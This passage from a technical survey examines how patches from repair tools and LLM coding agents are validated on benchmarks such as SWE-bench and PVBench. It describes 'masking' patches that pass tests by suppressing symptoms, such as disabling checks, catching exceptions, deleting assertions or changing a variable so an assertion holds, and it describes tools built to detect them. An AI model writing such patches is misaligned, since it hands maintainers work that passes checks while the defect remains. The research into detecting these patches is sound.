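The other 257 patches were labeled "correct". Of these, 160 were copies of the reference fix apart from formatting and comments, and they passed every test. The tests flagged 16 of the remaining 97.

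Ten of the 16 alarms were right, and the researchers who had published the patches agreed that those patches had been mislabeled. In two of these cases, the repair tool CapGen had inserted the right statement one or two lines too early, which made the program run out of memory on some inputs. Someone reading the patch could easily miss the mistake.

The other six were false alarms:

| Cause | Patches | What happened |
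|---|---|---|
| Meaningless input | 1 | The test set a numerical tolerance to a negative value |
| Same exception, different place | 2 | Both versions threw the same exception, but from different methods |
| Rounding | 1 | The results differed in the fifteenth decimal place |
| Weakness in the reference fix | 2 | The patch threw an exception where the reference fix carried on |

One of the patches in the last row, generated by the repair tool Arja for a bug in a mathematics library, throws an exception on an illegal "not a number" value. Here it is the developers' reference fix that hides the error, by silently ignoring the value, so the test rejected the patch that reported it.

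Ye and colleagues give a false-alarm rate of 2.3% (6 of 257 patches), which is low partly because copies of the reference fix can't fail. Without the copies and the ten mislabelled patches, the rate is about 7% (6 of 87). The higher rate is more relevant to language models, which often write correct fixes that differ from the developers' own.

### PatchDiff

Random test generators have trouble with large Python projects, which may need a database or a custom test framework before any code will run. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) had a language model write the tests instead. They studied 877 plausible patches for SWE-bench Verified from the coding agents CodeStory, Learn-by-Interact and OpenHands.

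Before generating any tests, Wang and colleagues ran all the test files that the projects already had. SWE-bench uses only the ones that the developers changed along with their fix. In the full run, 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) broke something that worked under the reference fix.

Their tool, PatchDiff, then looks for differences between a patch and the reference fix that no existing test reveals. It skips any patch identical to the fix. For the rest, it runs the project's tests and records the chain of calls from each test to the changed code. The first function in the chain that isn't itself part of a test becomes a target for testing. For example, if a patch changes `is_valid`, the target is `is_valid` when the tests call it directly, but `login` when they reach it only through `login`. Developers already test these functions directly, so they probably have definite expectations about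 them. PatchDiff keeps at most ten targets, starting with those that have the shortest call chains to the changed code.

For each target, GPT-4o mini receives both patches, the relevant code and an example of how a test reaches the change. Its task is to compare the patches and write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. It makes ten attempts per target. If a test fails on both patches, the model can try to repair it up to twice.

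Finally, PatchDiff discards tests that exercise anything other than the target functions, and runs the rest 20 times with each patch. It keeps a test only if it passes all 20 times with one patch and fails at least once with the other. The repetition removes most tests whose results vary by chance.

PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (30%), and 215 of those 260 had passed all the developers' tests. Two general-purpose test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, found no differences on the 133 patches whose Python version they supported, mainly because they rarely produced a test. PatchDiff found differences for 56 of the same 133.

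PatchDiff still missed about a third of the patches that the developers' tests had already shown to be wrong, finding no difference for 23 of 68. A patch that it doesn't flag may therefore be wrong, even though the model had access to the reference fix while it wrote the tests.

### What the 260 differences were

Wang and colleagues examined a sample of 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51. In two of the four correct cases, the difference came from a change in the reference fix that was unrelated to the issue. In the other two, the test used an input for which the program has no defined behaviour.

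Most undecided cases result from missing requirements. In one, the plotting library matplotlib crashed when a user tried to save a figure object to a file. The agent's patch drops the figure's link to its drawing surface, so the link is empty after loading, while the reference fix keeps the drawing surface accessible. The issue requires only that the crash stop and doesn't specify what should happen after loading.

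The estimated share of wrong patches depends heavily on these 51. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of the 877 patches are wrong, assuming that 22 in every 77 flagged patches are wrong and adding the 23 that only the developers' tests caught. If all the undecided patches are wrong as well, the figure rises to 31%. Neither figure includes wrong patches that both checks missed.

To see how many of the wrong patches are masking patches, we can start from the reasons Wang and colleagues give for rejecting them:

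| Why the patch is wrong | Patches | Could it be masking? |
|---|---|---|
| It resolves the issue but breaks other behaviour | 11 | Yes, if it disabled a check, as D does |
| It fixes only some of the inputs in the issue | 6 | Yes, if it returns a wrong answer for the rest, as E does |
| It adds a change unrelated to the issue | 3 | Unlikely |
| It contains a plain coding error | 2 | Unlikely |

At least one of the 11 is a clear case. The algebra library SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates. When a user switched off automatic evaluation, it also rejected points with ordinary coordinates, because the check treated an unevaluated expression as an imaginary part. CodeStory's patch makes the whole check run only when automatic evaluation is on.

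With evaluation off, the patch removes every correct error along with the false one. The reference fix keeps the check and makes it test properly whether the imaginary part is zero. PatchDiff exposed the patch's flaw with a test that creates an imaginary point with evaluation off and expects the error. Like an expired string token, this input belongs to the group that used to fail wrongly, but it should still be refused.

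One of the six partial fixes is clearly not masking, because the program still raises an error on the inputs the patch missed. That leaves ten regressions and five partial fixes that might be masking, so the total could be from 1 to 16 of the 22.

A second classification sorts the 77 patches by how they differ from the reference fix. In 36 cases the agent's patch makes the same change in a different way, and in 21 it adds behaviour that the reference fix lacks. Thirteen of those 21 handle extra situations, for instance with a special case or a safety check, which fits the habit of adding guards that Ebrahimi and colleagues found. Such additions caused 8 of the 22 wrong patches. However, the classification doesn't separate guards that hide a fault from guards that handle it properly.

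### Adding tests to a benchmark

PatchDiff writes tests for one patch at a time, while two related projects wrote tests for each task and ran them on every agent's patches.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the issue, the original tests and the project's code. The model chose where new tests belonged, narrowing from files to functions to lines, and then wrote them. If an agent's patch and the reference fix behaved differently on a new test, two of the researchers reviewed the case. The team found weak tests in 26 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of the 584 passing patches that agents had submitted for those tasks, 92 (16%) were wrong.

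They also found that SWE-bench sometimes parsed its test logs incorrectly, for example when a test's name and result appeared on separate lines. Correcting this exposed 79 patches that should not have passed. No new tests were needed to catch these or the 68 that failed the projects' existing tests.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more aggressive system that some of the same researchers built later. The system gives GPT-5 the reference fix as well as the issue, and GPT-5 writes tests for unusual cases. GPT-5 then reviews the tests for details specific to the reference fix, such as the exact wording of an error message, and loosens any tests that require them. Next, the system identifies the lines that affect the changed code or depend on it, and generates tests to run any of those lines that are still uncovered.

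In the last stage, GPT-5 writes variants of the reference fix that pass the developers' tests but are meant to be subtly wrong. In one task, a file reader had to accept the marker "NO" in any mix of upper and lower case, and a variant accepted only "NO" and "no". If a wrong variant also passes the new tests, the model writes another test to catch it. If a variant is equivalent to the reference fix but fails a test, the model loosens that test. A majority vote of three model judgements decides which variants are equivalent.

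The results suggest that covering a line isn't enough to catch a masking patch. The first batch of tests rejected at least one previously passing patch in 190 tasks. Adding tests for the remaining uncovered lines raised that to 198, and adding tests to catch deliberately wrong fixes raised it to 251. For the login-token bug, a model asked for a wrong fix that passes the existing tests could easily write E. The model would then have to find the expired string token to reject E.

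Across the 30 highest-ranked agents, SWE-ABS rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. UTBoost's tests rejected 105 of the same patches, across 10 tasks.

Before counting the 2,184 rejections, Yu and colleagues manually inspected all 500 tasks and repaired or removed new tests that required something specific to the reference fix. They found such tests in 53 tasks. In one, the bug made the testing tool pytest crash when it displayed certain binary values. The reference fix happened to shorten the displayed text to 42 characters, and a generated test required every fix to do the same.

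With those 53 tasks left out, SWE-ABS rejects 1,683 patches (15.2%). The other 501 rejections, nearly a quarter of the total, come from tasks whose tests had needed repair. Yu and colleagues describe 53 of 500 as a 10.6% false-negative rate, but this is a share of tasks, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. They also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error, with no category for correct patches, and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

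### When is a difference an error?

Wu and colleagues suggest that a difference is strong evidence against a patch if the program is supposed to handle the input and the expected behaviour follows from the requirements. The negative tolerance in the mathematics library fails the first condition, and the 42-character limit fails the second.

Other rejections are harder to judge. SWE-ABS rejects 25 patches to Django's database client because they pass a password on without first converting it to text. They work when the password is text but fail when it is a number, which the reference fix handles. The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, is a request to pass the password in a different way, with no mention of numeric passwords. Whether the 25 patches are faulty therefore depends on whether Django's users ever enter a password as a number.

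A test can pass on the reference fix and fail on the buggy program, yet still reject correct patches. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, which accepted only 49% of the correct patches for its task.

The second condition is usually the difficult one for masking patches. A project that treats tokens with unreadable dates as valid would reject C and accept E on "soon". The expired token "500" is better evidence, because the function is meant to reject expired tokens and the bug report gives no reason to exempt strings. The imaginary point in SymPy is also good evidence, because there too the patch stops the program from rejecting something the original check was meant to reject.

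### Benchmarks and live repair

Benchmarks suit this method because they come with a reference fix and one set of tests can check any number of patches. SWE-ABS cost about $1,250 for all 500 tasks, or roughly 11 cents for each of the 11,041 patches. In Ye and colleagues' study, generating the tests took about 246 hours of computing, but tests that other researchers had already published for the same bugs caught 219 of the 381 overfitting patches.

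A new bug has no reference fix, so Xin and Reiss propose using DiffTGen to show a developer an input on which the buggy and patched programs differ. The developer would choose the correct output, which would become a new test, and the repair tool would search again. In their experiments, a repair tool that used DiffTGen's tests could avoid some overfitting patches and go on to find correct ones.

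Choosing which differences to show is difficult. The unpatched `is_valid` crashes on every string token and E accepts every one, so the two programs differ on every string. Most of these differences either reflect the repair the developer wanted or come from nonsense strings such as "soon". With C as a reference, a tool can discard "2000" and keep "500". Without C, the tool needs another way to single out an expired token such as "500".

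## Can generated tests work without a trusted fix?

PatchDiff and SWE-ABS get the correct output for an input by running the reference fix. A new bug has no reference fix yet, so a generated test needs another way to establish that `is_valid` should return `False` for the expired token "500".

The simplest substitute for a trusted fix is a crash detector. *Program Repair by Fuzzing over Patch and Input Space* (2023) describes a tool that keeps a pool of plausible patches, generates new inputs, and removes any patch that crashes on one of them. Every run that doesn't crash counts as a pass, so masking patches like E tend to stay in the pool.

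The buggy program can also substitute for a trusted fix. A generator can run the unpatched `is_valid` on new tokens and record whatever it does as the expected result. For the integer 500, it records `False`, which is right, and the resulting test rejects D and R. For the string "500", it records a `TypeError`. A test that expects this error rejects E and G, but it also rejects C, because it passes only if the bug remains.

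*Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (2018) studies generated tests as extra constraints on Nopol, using 224 Java bugs. It reports that where patches broke something that used to work, the extra tests reduced the problem in 16 of 19 relevant cases. Where patches fixed only part of the bug, the tests helped in two cases and made things worse in two. Tests like these can catch D and R because both break the check on integers, while E and G only leave the fix incomplete.

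### PATCH-SIM compares runs

Xiong and colleagues' method, PATCH-SIM, doesn't need the correct outputs for generated tests. They assume that a correct patch barely changes the runs that already worked and clearly changes the runs that failed.

1. Randoop writes new inputs that reach the patched method. Xiong and colleagues used up to 20 per patch, and about seven on average.
2. PATCH-SIM runs each input on the buggy program and records the order in which statements execute. It then finds the existing test whose run is most similar. If that test passes, PATCH-SIM treats the new input as passing too, and otherwise as failing. It discards ties.
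3. It runs each test before and after the patch, and measures how much the sequence of statements changed.

The measure uses the longest series of statements that appears in both runs in the same order:

```text
change = 1 - (length of that shared series / length of the longer run)
```

PATCH-SIM rejects a patch if the largest change among passing tests is 0.25 or more, or at least as large as the average change among failing tests.

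Suppose the old tests for `is_valid` use one unexpired integer token, which passes, and one unexpired string token, which fails. Suppose also that ten statements run up to and including the `decode` line. On the integer token, the unpatched function runs 12 statements. Patch R runs 11, ten of which also run in the unpatched function, so the change is 1 − 10/12, or 0.17. The table treats C's edited comparison as the same statement as the original and doesn't count `try` or `except`.

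| Patch | Change on the integer token | Change on the string token | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.08 | 0.09 | accept |
| R | 0.17 | 0.09 | reject |
| E | 0 | 0.08 | accept |
| G | 0.08 | 0.17 | accept |
| C (correct) | 0 | 0.08 | accept |

Patches D and R give the same answers, but PATCH-SIM accepts only D, because D skips just the comparison while R also replaces the last line. An expired integer token would count against D, but PATCH-SIM discards that input because its run is equally similar to those of both old tests.

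More inputs wouldn't expose E. On "500", the unpatched function crashes at the same line as in the failing test, so PATCH-SIM classifies the input as failing and requires the patch to change the run. E and C both change it by 0.08, and PATCH-SIM can't determine whether the new answer is right.

On 139 Java patches, PATCH-SIM rejected 62 of the 110 overfitting ones (56%) and kept all 29 correct ones. With only the existing tests, it still rejected 54, so the generated inputs added eight. Kali's `if (true) return;` patch in the charting library shows why the approach can work. The patch makes a passing test that used to draw a chart skip the whole method, which is a large change even though the test never checks the picture.

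Randoop contributed to 27 of the 48 misses by generating no input that exposed the fault. In 21 misses, only one failing test reached the patched method, so PATCH-SIM had few or no passing runs to compare.

PATCH-SIM also rejected 16 of 194 fixes written by developers (8%). In ten of the 16, the program behaved almost as before but ran different statements, for instance by calling another method that does the same job. This helps explain why later trials on other patches found more false rejections. A coding agent's correct patch could be rejected for the same reason if it restructures a function.

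### Opad looks for new crashes

*Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair* (Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues, 2017) describes Opad, which checks patches to C programs for new crashes and memory problems. A fuzzer randomly changes the developers' test inputs and keeps the new inputs that reach new parts of the program. Opad runs each input on the buggy program and the patched one, using Valgrind to detect memory errors and leaks. It rejects a patch if the patched program crashes on an input that didn't crash the buggy one, or if it has more memory problems.

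Opad has to compare the patched program with the buggy one because large programs contain other bugs, which a correct patch doesn't fix. If Opad had also counted failures that occur in both versions, it would have rejected correct patches for 53% of the bugs in the study.

Opad rejected 321 (75%) of 427 overfitting patches from GenProg, AE, Kali and SPR. But 238 of the 321 are SPR patches for a single libtiff bug. Without them, Opad rejected 83 of 189, or 44%.

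Opad also rejected the correct patch for the same libtiff bug. The buggy program stopped early, while the repaired one continued until it reached an outdated assertion and crashed. In total, Opad rejected correct patches for three bugs and kept them for ten.

A new crash can expose a masking patch if the disabled code protected something later in the program. In another libtiff bug, a warning and a recalculation meant for malformed images also ran on some good ones. SPR added `&& 0` to the condition, so the recalculation never ran, and fuzzed malformed images revealed the problem. After Opad rejected 13 wrong patches for this bug, SPR found the correct one.

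The expiry check in `is_valid` doesn't prevent any crashes. D, R, E and G never crash on a token that the unpatched function could handle, so Opad accepts all four. It also accepts C's crash on "soon", because the unpatched function crashes there too. But if the fuzzer tried an infinite expiry time, Opad would reject C, because Python can compare infinity with `now` but can't convert it to an integer.

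Crash checks are even less effective for Java, which already prevents many memory errors. Opad detected none of Xiong and colleagues' 110 overfitting patches with up to 20 inputs per patch, and three with up to 50.

The oracle was a bigger limitation than the supply of inputs. For one of the C bugs, Yang and colleagues judged 2,310 of 5,967 generated inputs relevant. Some of these might have exposed more bad patches if the oracle had detected more than crashes and memory errors.

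### Poracle asks a person what must stay the same

Ismayilzada, Ur Rahman and colleagues (2023), in *Poracle*, get part of the oracle from the developer. The developer takes the failing test, replaces its fixed values with variables, and adds a *preservation condition*. This describes the inputs on which the patched program must give the same output as the buggy one:

```text
for every input x: if condition(x) holds, then buggy(x) = patched(x)
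```

A fuzzer then searches for an input that meets the condition but makes the original and patched programs give different outputs. If it finds one, Poracle rejects the patch and can show the input to the developer. The developer does not have to specify what the repair should change.

For `is_valid`, a natural condition is that "exp" is an integer. An "exp" of 500 then exposes D and R, which return `True` where the buggy function returned `False`. If the condition covers every finite number, an "exp" of 500.5 also exposes G, which accepts any value that isn't an integer. Tests under this wider condition don't expose C as long as `now` is a whole number.

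| Check | D | R | E | G | C (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results copied from the buggy program, all tokens | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| PATCH-SIM | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Opad, finite expiry times | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Poracle, "exp" is an integer | rejects | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Poracle, "exp" is a finite number | rejects | rejects | accepts | rejects | accepts |

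No preservation condition can reject E without also rejecting C. E differs from the buggy function only on inputs where that function crashes, and there is no good behaviour to preserve on those inputs.

In a test on 458 Java patches, 99% of those Poracle rejected were overfitting. ODS caught more of the overfitting patches but had the lowest precision of the tools compared. For example, the repair tool JAID produced 1,263 patches for one bug in a mathematics library. PATCH-SIM missed all 14 wrong patches for this bug in the researchers' dataset, and ODS rejected the correct one.

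When Ismayilzada and colleagues applied Poracle to JAID's ranked lists, developers had 108 fewer patches to read per bug on average, and no correct patch was lost. Participants in a 66-person study found the correct patch more often with Poracle than by reading alone.

Exposing patch E requires a condition on strings. For example, a string token should get the same answer as the integer it spells, so "500" and 500 should both give `False`. This condition exposes E and G, and the integer condition exposes D and R, so together they reject all four masking patches without a reference fix. Somebody still has to think of the rule and know that the project wants it.

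### Tests written from the bug report

A language model can try to infer such a rule from the bug report. Ahmed and colleagues measured how often the resulting tests accept bad patches, using 449 tasks from TDD-Bench Verified, which is drawn from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, Agentless wrote a patch and another system, e-Otter++, wrote a test from the issue. Both systems used the same underlying model. The researchers then ran the developers' hidden tests on every patch that passed its generated test.

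| Model | Failed hidden tests, first patches | Failed hidden tests, after refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 of 229 (21.8%) | 64 of 251 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 58 of 176 (33.0%) | 71 of 198 (35.9%) |

In the refinement stage, the model received the reason a patch had failed its generated test and could revise the patch or the test for up to 15 rounds. Of the 220 Claude patches that had failed at first, 22 passed their generated tests after refinement, but 14 of those failed the hidden tests. For GPT-4o, 13 of 22 failed the hidden tests. These high failure rates are probably due in part to the tasks being harder to begin with. Claude's net gain was five solved tasks, because one of the eight patches that passed the hidden tests had already been correct before refinement and two other correct patches became wrong.

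One refined patch hides an error. The bug was that a Django admin page displayed JSON values in Python's notation, and the generated test checked one simple value. The refined patch tries to convert the value to JSON, catches any error, and then shows the placeholder for an empty field. The hidden test includes a value that JSON can't represent and expects the page to display it in Python's notation. The patch would show an administrator an empty field where there was data.

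Withholding the generated test from the model didn't solve the problem. When Claude received only a pass or fail result for its patch, 8 of 14 newly passing patches failed the hidden tests, as did 11 of 16 from GPT-4o. Even when the models had access to the developers' tests for the issue, 13 of 223 Claude patches and 22 of 194 GPT-4o patches passed those tests but broke something else.

Newer models still write tests that accept wrong patches. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) examines an agent that used GPT-5-mini to write a fix and a test together for 433 tasks. The fix was wrong in 166 tasks. In 80 of these, the test was valid in the usual sense, since it failed on the buggy program and passed on the reference fix, but it also passed on the agent's own wrong fix.

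### When the test repeats the misreading

In the other 86 tasks, both the fix and the test were wrong. If these errors were independent, we would expect about 46 such tasks. The fix was wrong in 72% of the tasks with a bad test and 26% of the tasks with a valid one.

The login-token bug shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model reads the report of a crash on a valid string token and concludes that string expiry times don't count. It writes patch E, and then this test:

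```python
assert is_valid(token_with_exp("500"), now=1000)
```

The test fails on the buggy function, which crashes, and passes after E. It also rejects C. These results show that the patch matches the model's interpretation of the report, but rerunning the test won't reveal that the interpretation is wrong. A second test based on the same interpretation would probably give the same results.

Shared misreadings may not explain all 86 cases. Some issues are hard or vague, and two people working separately would also make more mistakes on those.

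### Writing wrong fixes on purpose

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* proposes a method called CoHarden to address both problems. It first separates tests that pass on the reference fix into rigorous and lax ones. In one SymPy bug, the program left out brackets when it printed certain fractions. A lax test checked only that the output differed from the known wrong string, so it accepted a fix that simplified the expression before printing without correcting the faulty check in the code. A rigorous test specified the exact output.

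The researchers classified tests by having a model write 280 wrong variants of each reference fix and counting those that passed the generated test but failed the developers' test. They then gave the tests to a repair agent. With rigorous tests, its success rate rose from 67.3% to 75.8%. With lax tests it stayed at 69.5%, and with tests that didn't pass on the reference fix it fell from 44.5% to 40.9%. Part of the gain follows from how the tests were classified, because "rigorous" means agreeing with the developers' tests, which also decide whether the agent succeeded.

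CoHarden has no reference fix, so it uses the agent's current fix instead:

1. The agent writes a test before it edits any source code. Its instructions are to rely on what the reporter observed, such as an error message or a wrong value, and to verify any claim about what the program should do.
2. The agent looks for the cause, writes a fix and strengthens the test. The test must fail without the fix and pass with it.
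3. A model writes up to 12 deliberately wrong variants of the fix, three of each kind. *Symptom suppression* hides the error that the test looks for, for instance by catching an exception. An *incomplete fix* repairs only some of the affected cases. An *input-specific shortcut* handles the test's own input separately. *Behaviour substitution* replaces the key operation with a similar but wrong one.
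4. CoHarden runs these variants against the new test and the previous one. If more than 20% of them pass the new test but fail the previous one, it goes back to the first test, keeps the fix, and shows the agent which variants got through. Otherwise it stops, provided that the test has changed. It allows five rounds.

Patch E is a variant of C that suppresses the symptom, and G is close to a shortcut that works only for specific inputs. A model with access to C could easily write both. If E passed an agent's test, the agent might well add an expired string token.

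But step 4 doesn't require the test to reject E. Suppose the first test uses only an unexpired string token and the second adds an integer token. E passes both, so it doesn't count as a variant that only the new test accepts, and CoHarden can stop there. The rule prevents a test from becoming much weaker, which is a lower standard than rejecting every known wrong fix. Only 106 of the 433 tasks reached a second batch of variants.

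Even so, the method solved more tasks. The table gives results with GPT-5-mini. A test is valid if it fails on the buggy program and passes on the reference fix.

| Version | Tasks solved | Valid tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 69.4% | 78.9% |
| Without writing the test first | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Without the wrong variants | 61.0% | 82.6% |
| Without either | 61.4% | 72.7% |
| Five rounds of general "review and improve" feedback | 63.8% | 66.7% |

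Neither part helps much alone. If the first test already contains the misreading, strengthening it only makes the agent's mistake more consistent. A good first test that isn't strengthened stays too lax, which explains how the third row can have the most valid tests and the fewest solved tasks. Strengthening also lowered the share of valid tests from 83.3% to 78.9%, perhaps because some tests became too specific.

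The full method cost $0.84 per task, compared with $0.56 for the version without either part. With Claude Opus 4.5, the full method solved 78.7% of tasks at a cost of $18.07, compared with 70.8% at $13.99. A task counts as solved if the patch passes the developers' tests, even if the patch masks the bug. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* doesn't report symptom suppression separately, so we can't tell how many masking patches the method prevented.

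### The cost in correct patches

False rejections seem to be the bigger problem for generated tests. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment from SWT-Bench, a benchmark of tests written from bug reports. The experiment used such tests to filter generated fixes. Of the fixes the filter accepted, 47.8% passed the benchmark's own tests, but the filter rejected 80% of the fixes that would have passed them.

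Lu and colleagues measured both kinds of error on a much larger scale. Their benchmark, SWEPatchTest, has 619 tasks in ten programming languages, with 27,749 correct patches and 54,830 incorrect ones from coding agents. Each agent writes tests for an issue without seeing these patches, and the benchmark then runs the tests on all of them.

| Model | Reproduces the issue | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Every verdict right |
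|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.29% | 88.57% | 50.20% | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11% | 83.74% | 62.19% | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17% | 85.91% | 66.76% | 7.11% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.12% | 80.24% | 40.64% | 5.98% |

The last column is the share of tasks on which the tests reproduce the issue, reject every incorrect patch and accept every correct one. This standard is strict because a task has about 133 patches on average, and a single wrong verdict fails it. Lu and colleagues also left out the tasks whose bugs every model in a trial group could reproduce. The middle columns are more useful for choosing a filter. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected nearly nine in ten incorrect patches but accepted only half of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests were more balanced, rejecting 74% of incorrect patches and accepting 76% of correct ones.

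One of GPT-5.6 Sol's tests, for the web server Caddy, accepted a patch labelled incorrect and rejected one labelled correct. The issue concerned a setting that lists several network addresses. The test accepted the first patch because it ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check. The issue doesn't specify the order, and a developer could reasonably disagree with that patch's label. The test rejected the second patch because it required an error when the list was empty, which neither the issue nor the official tests mention.

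Lu and colleagues label a patch correct if it passes the official tests. If those tests miss a masking patch, it is labelled correct, and a generated test that exposes it is wrongly counted as rejecting a correct patch. The 88.57% also covers patches that the official tests already catch, which may be easier to detect than the masking patches they miss.

Models can learn to write more discriminating tests. Lu and colleagues trained a small model on either examples of tests that reproduced the issue or examples of tests that also separated good patches from bad ones. With the same amount of training data, the first set led to fully correct verdicts on 2.26% of tasks and the second on 3.23%. Doubling the second set raised this to 3.88%, compared with 1.29% for a model trained only on repairs. The larger set also raised the model's average repair success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 67.5%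 to 71.8%.

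## How many security fixes only hide the crash?

Masking is a particular risk with security bugs because the usual evidence for one is a crash. A bug report often includes a *proof-of-concept input* (PoC) that triggers the vulnerability. *PATCHEVAL* (2025) describes the common way to check a repair, in which a patch passes if the PoC no longer works on the patched program and the project's existing unit tests still pass.

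A PoC is a weaker test than the unexpired string token in the login example. The correct answer there was `True`, so a patch that refused every string token would have failed the test. A PoC usually has no expected answer, so a patch counts as a fix whether the program returns the right result, returns a wrong one or rejects the input. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) calls such checks complete but not sound. They accept good patches, but also patches that leave the defect reachable by another route.

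### Two fixes for a PHP crash

PHP's `range()` function builds a list of values between two endpoints, which can be numbers or characters. Internally, PHP gives each data type a number, such as 5 for a floating-point number, 6 for a string and 7 for an array. If at least one endpoint looked like a string, `range()` added the two type numbers to decide what to do:

```text
if start_type + end_type < 12:
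    treat both endpoints as numbers
else:
    treat both endpoints as strings
```

The type codes of two strings add up to 12, but so do the codes 5 and 7. Given a pair of values with those codes, the function read a floating-point number as a string and crashed.

The developers replaced the sum with a separate check on each type, so that mixed endpoints go to the numeric code. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, compare this fix with one from an automated repair tool. The tool's patch keeps the faulty sum but raises an error if either endpoint isn't a string, just before the function reads the strings. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's old tests.

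But PHP allows mixed endpoints. The call `range(9.9, '0')` should return ten numbers, from 9.9 down to 0.9. With the tool's patch, it raises a `ValueError`. The developers added a test for this call along with their fix, and the tool's patch fails that test.

(The title of the developers' test gives `range(9.9, '0')` as the crashing call, while Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, give `range(9.9, [])`. An ordinary string would bring the first call's total to only 11. The `ValueError` shows that the call reached the string code anyway, so PHP must have given "0" a different type number.)

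The tool's patch fits the definition of a masking patch because it removes the crash but leaves the faulty sum that the crash revealed. It does less harm than patch E, though, because a user whose valid call fails with an error will probably report it.

### PVBench

Developers often write such a test by recording what the repaired program should do when given the PoC. Yu and colleagues built PVBench, a benchmark of 209 vulnerabilities from 20 C and C++ projects, each with such a test. They ran three repair systems with two models each, five times per vulnerability. In the table, a patch passes the basic checks if it stops the PoC and passes the old tests.

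| System | Model | Passed basic checks | Then failed the developer's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 873 | 350 (40%) |
| PatchAgent | GPT-4.1 | 798 | 333 (42%) |
| San2Patch | Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 215 (50%) |
| San2Patch | GPT-4.1 | 396 | 191 (48%) |
| SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 303 | 98 (32%) |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4.1 | 150 | 63 (42%) |

In total, 1,250 of the 2,952 patches that passed the basic checks failed the developer's tests (42.3%).

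For 59 of the 209 vulnerabilities, 30 attempts produced at least one patch that passed the basic checks but none that passed the developer's tests. Failures were common for null pointers and stack buffer overflows. Yu and colleagues suggest that models apply the standard remedy in these cases, a null check or a bounds check, without identifying the cause.

### Which failures leave the fault in place?

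A patch can fail a developer's test and still remove the vulnerability. To find out what went wrong, Yu and colleagues compared the patches with the developers' fixes by hand, including the 1,702 that had passed every test. Their two sets of results combine as follows:

| Verdict | Patches | Share of 2,952 |
|---|---|---|
| Passes, equivalent to the reference fix | 1,266 | 42.9% |
| Passes, but slower or less clear than the reference fix | 264 | 8.9% |
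| Passes by getting around a safety check | 172 | 5.8% |
| Fails, and changes a different function from the reference fix | 515 | 17.4% |
| Fails, in the right function, by breaking specified behaviour | 680 | 23.0% |
| Fails through poor coding practice | 55 | 1.9% |

The 172 patches in the third row are the clearest masking patches, and they passed even the developer's tests. Some prevent an out-of-bounds access by allocating far more memory than the program needs, without correcting the faulty index. Others delete a failing assertion, or change a variable just before it so that the condition holds.

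Many of the 515 patches in the fourth row probably mask the fault too. In one case, Python crashed when a program deleted a required field from a class and then created an object of that class. The tool added a null check in the general-purpose function where the crash occurred. The developers instead changed the code that creates the object so that it no longer treats the field as optional. But Yu and colleagues put patches in this row based on the location of the change, and a patch in a different function from the developers' can still fix the fault.

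If we count both rows as masking, the total is 687 patches, or 23% of those that passed the basic checks. This rough estimate could be too low. For example, the `range()` patch keeps the faulty sum but is in the fifth row because it changes the right function.

Other patches in the fifth row may have broken only a convention, such as the wording of an error message. Some tests for the XML library libxml2 compare error messages with stored text, so a patch could correctly reject a file and still fail. Yu and colleagues have no category for correct patches that a test wrongly marked as failing, so we can't tell how many there were.

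The smallest group is also mixed. One patch to the compiler LLVM adds two numbers and then checks whether the result overflowed. In C++ such overflow is undefined behaviour, which allows an optimising compiler to remove the check, so the fault could return in the compiled program. Another patch, to PHP, returns early on a null value, bypassing the developers' code for that case. The patch stops the crash, and the objection is mainly to how the function now handles errors.

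### Do newer models mask less?

Le and colleagues ran three generations of Claude on 112 bugs from 84 projects in C/C++, Go and Rust. All three used the OpenCode coding agent and received a bug description and build instructions, but no separate proof of concept.

| Model | Stops the PoC | Passes the developer's tests | Stops the PoC but fails the developer's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87 (77.7%) | 49 (43.8%) | 38 |
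| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 (84.8%) | 54 (48.2%) | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 101 (90.2%) | 68 (60.7%) | 33 |

Opus 4.7 stopped 14 more PoCs than Sonnet 4 and passed the developer's tests on 19 more bugs. Le and colleagues conclude that results on the developer's tests improve much more slowly than results on the PoC, which is true from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 but not across the whole range. Among patches that stop the PoC, the share that fail the developer's tests fell from 44% to 33%, which is still a lot. The projects' old tests offer little protection, since about 95% or more of each model's patches passed them.

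Giving the agent a PoC can widen the gap between the number of crashes it stops and the number of bugs on which it passes the developer's tests. When Sonnet 4 received the PoCs for the 62 Go bugs, which are short, readable programs, the number of crashes it stopped rose from 43 to 59, but the number of bugs on which it passed the tests rose only from 26 to 30. For the 25 C/C++ bugs, whose PoCs are mostly unreadable binary files, providing the PoC changed neither number. Huang and colleagues also saw the gap widen when their agent could test for Linux kernel crashes.

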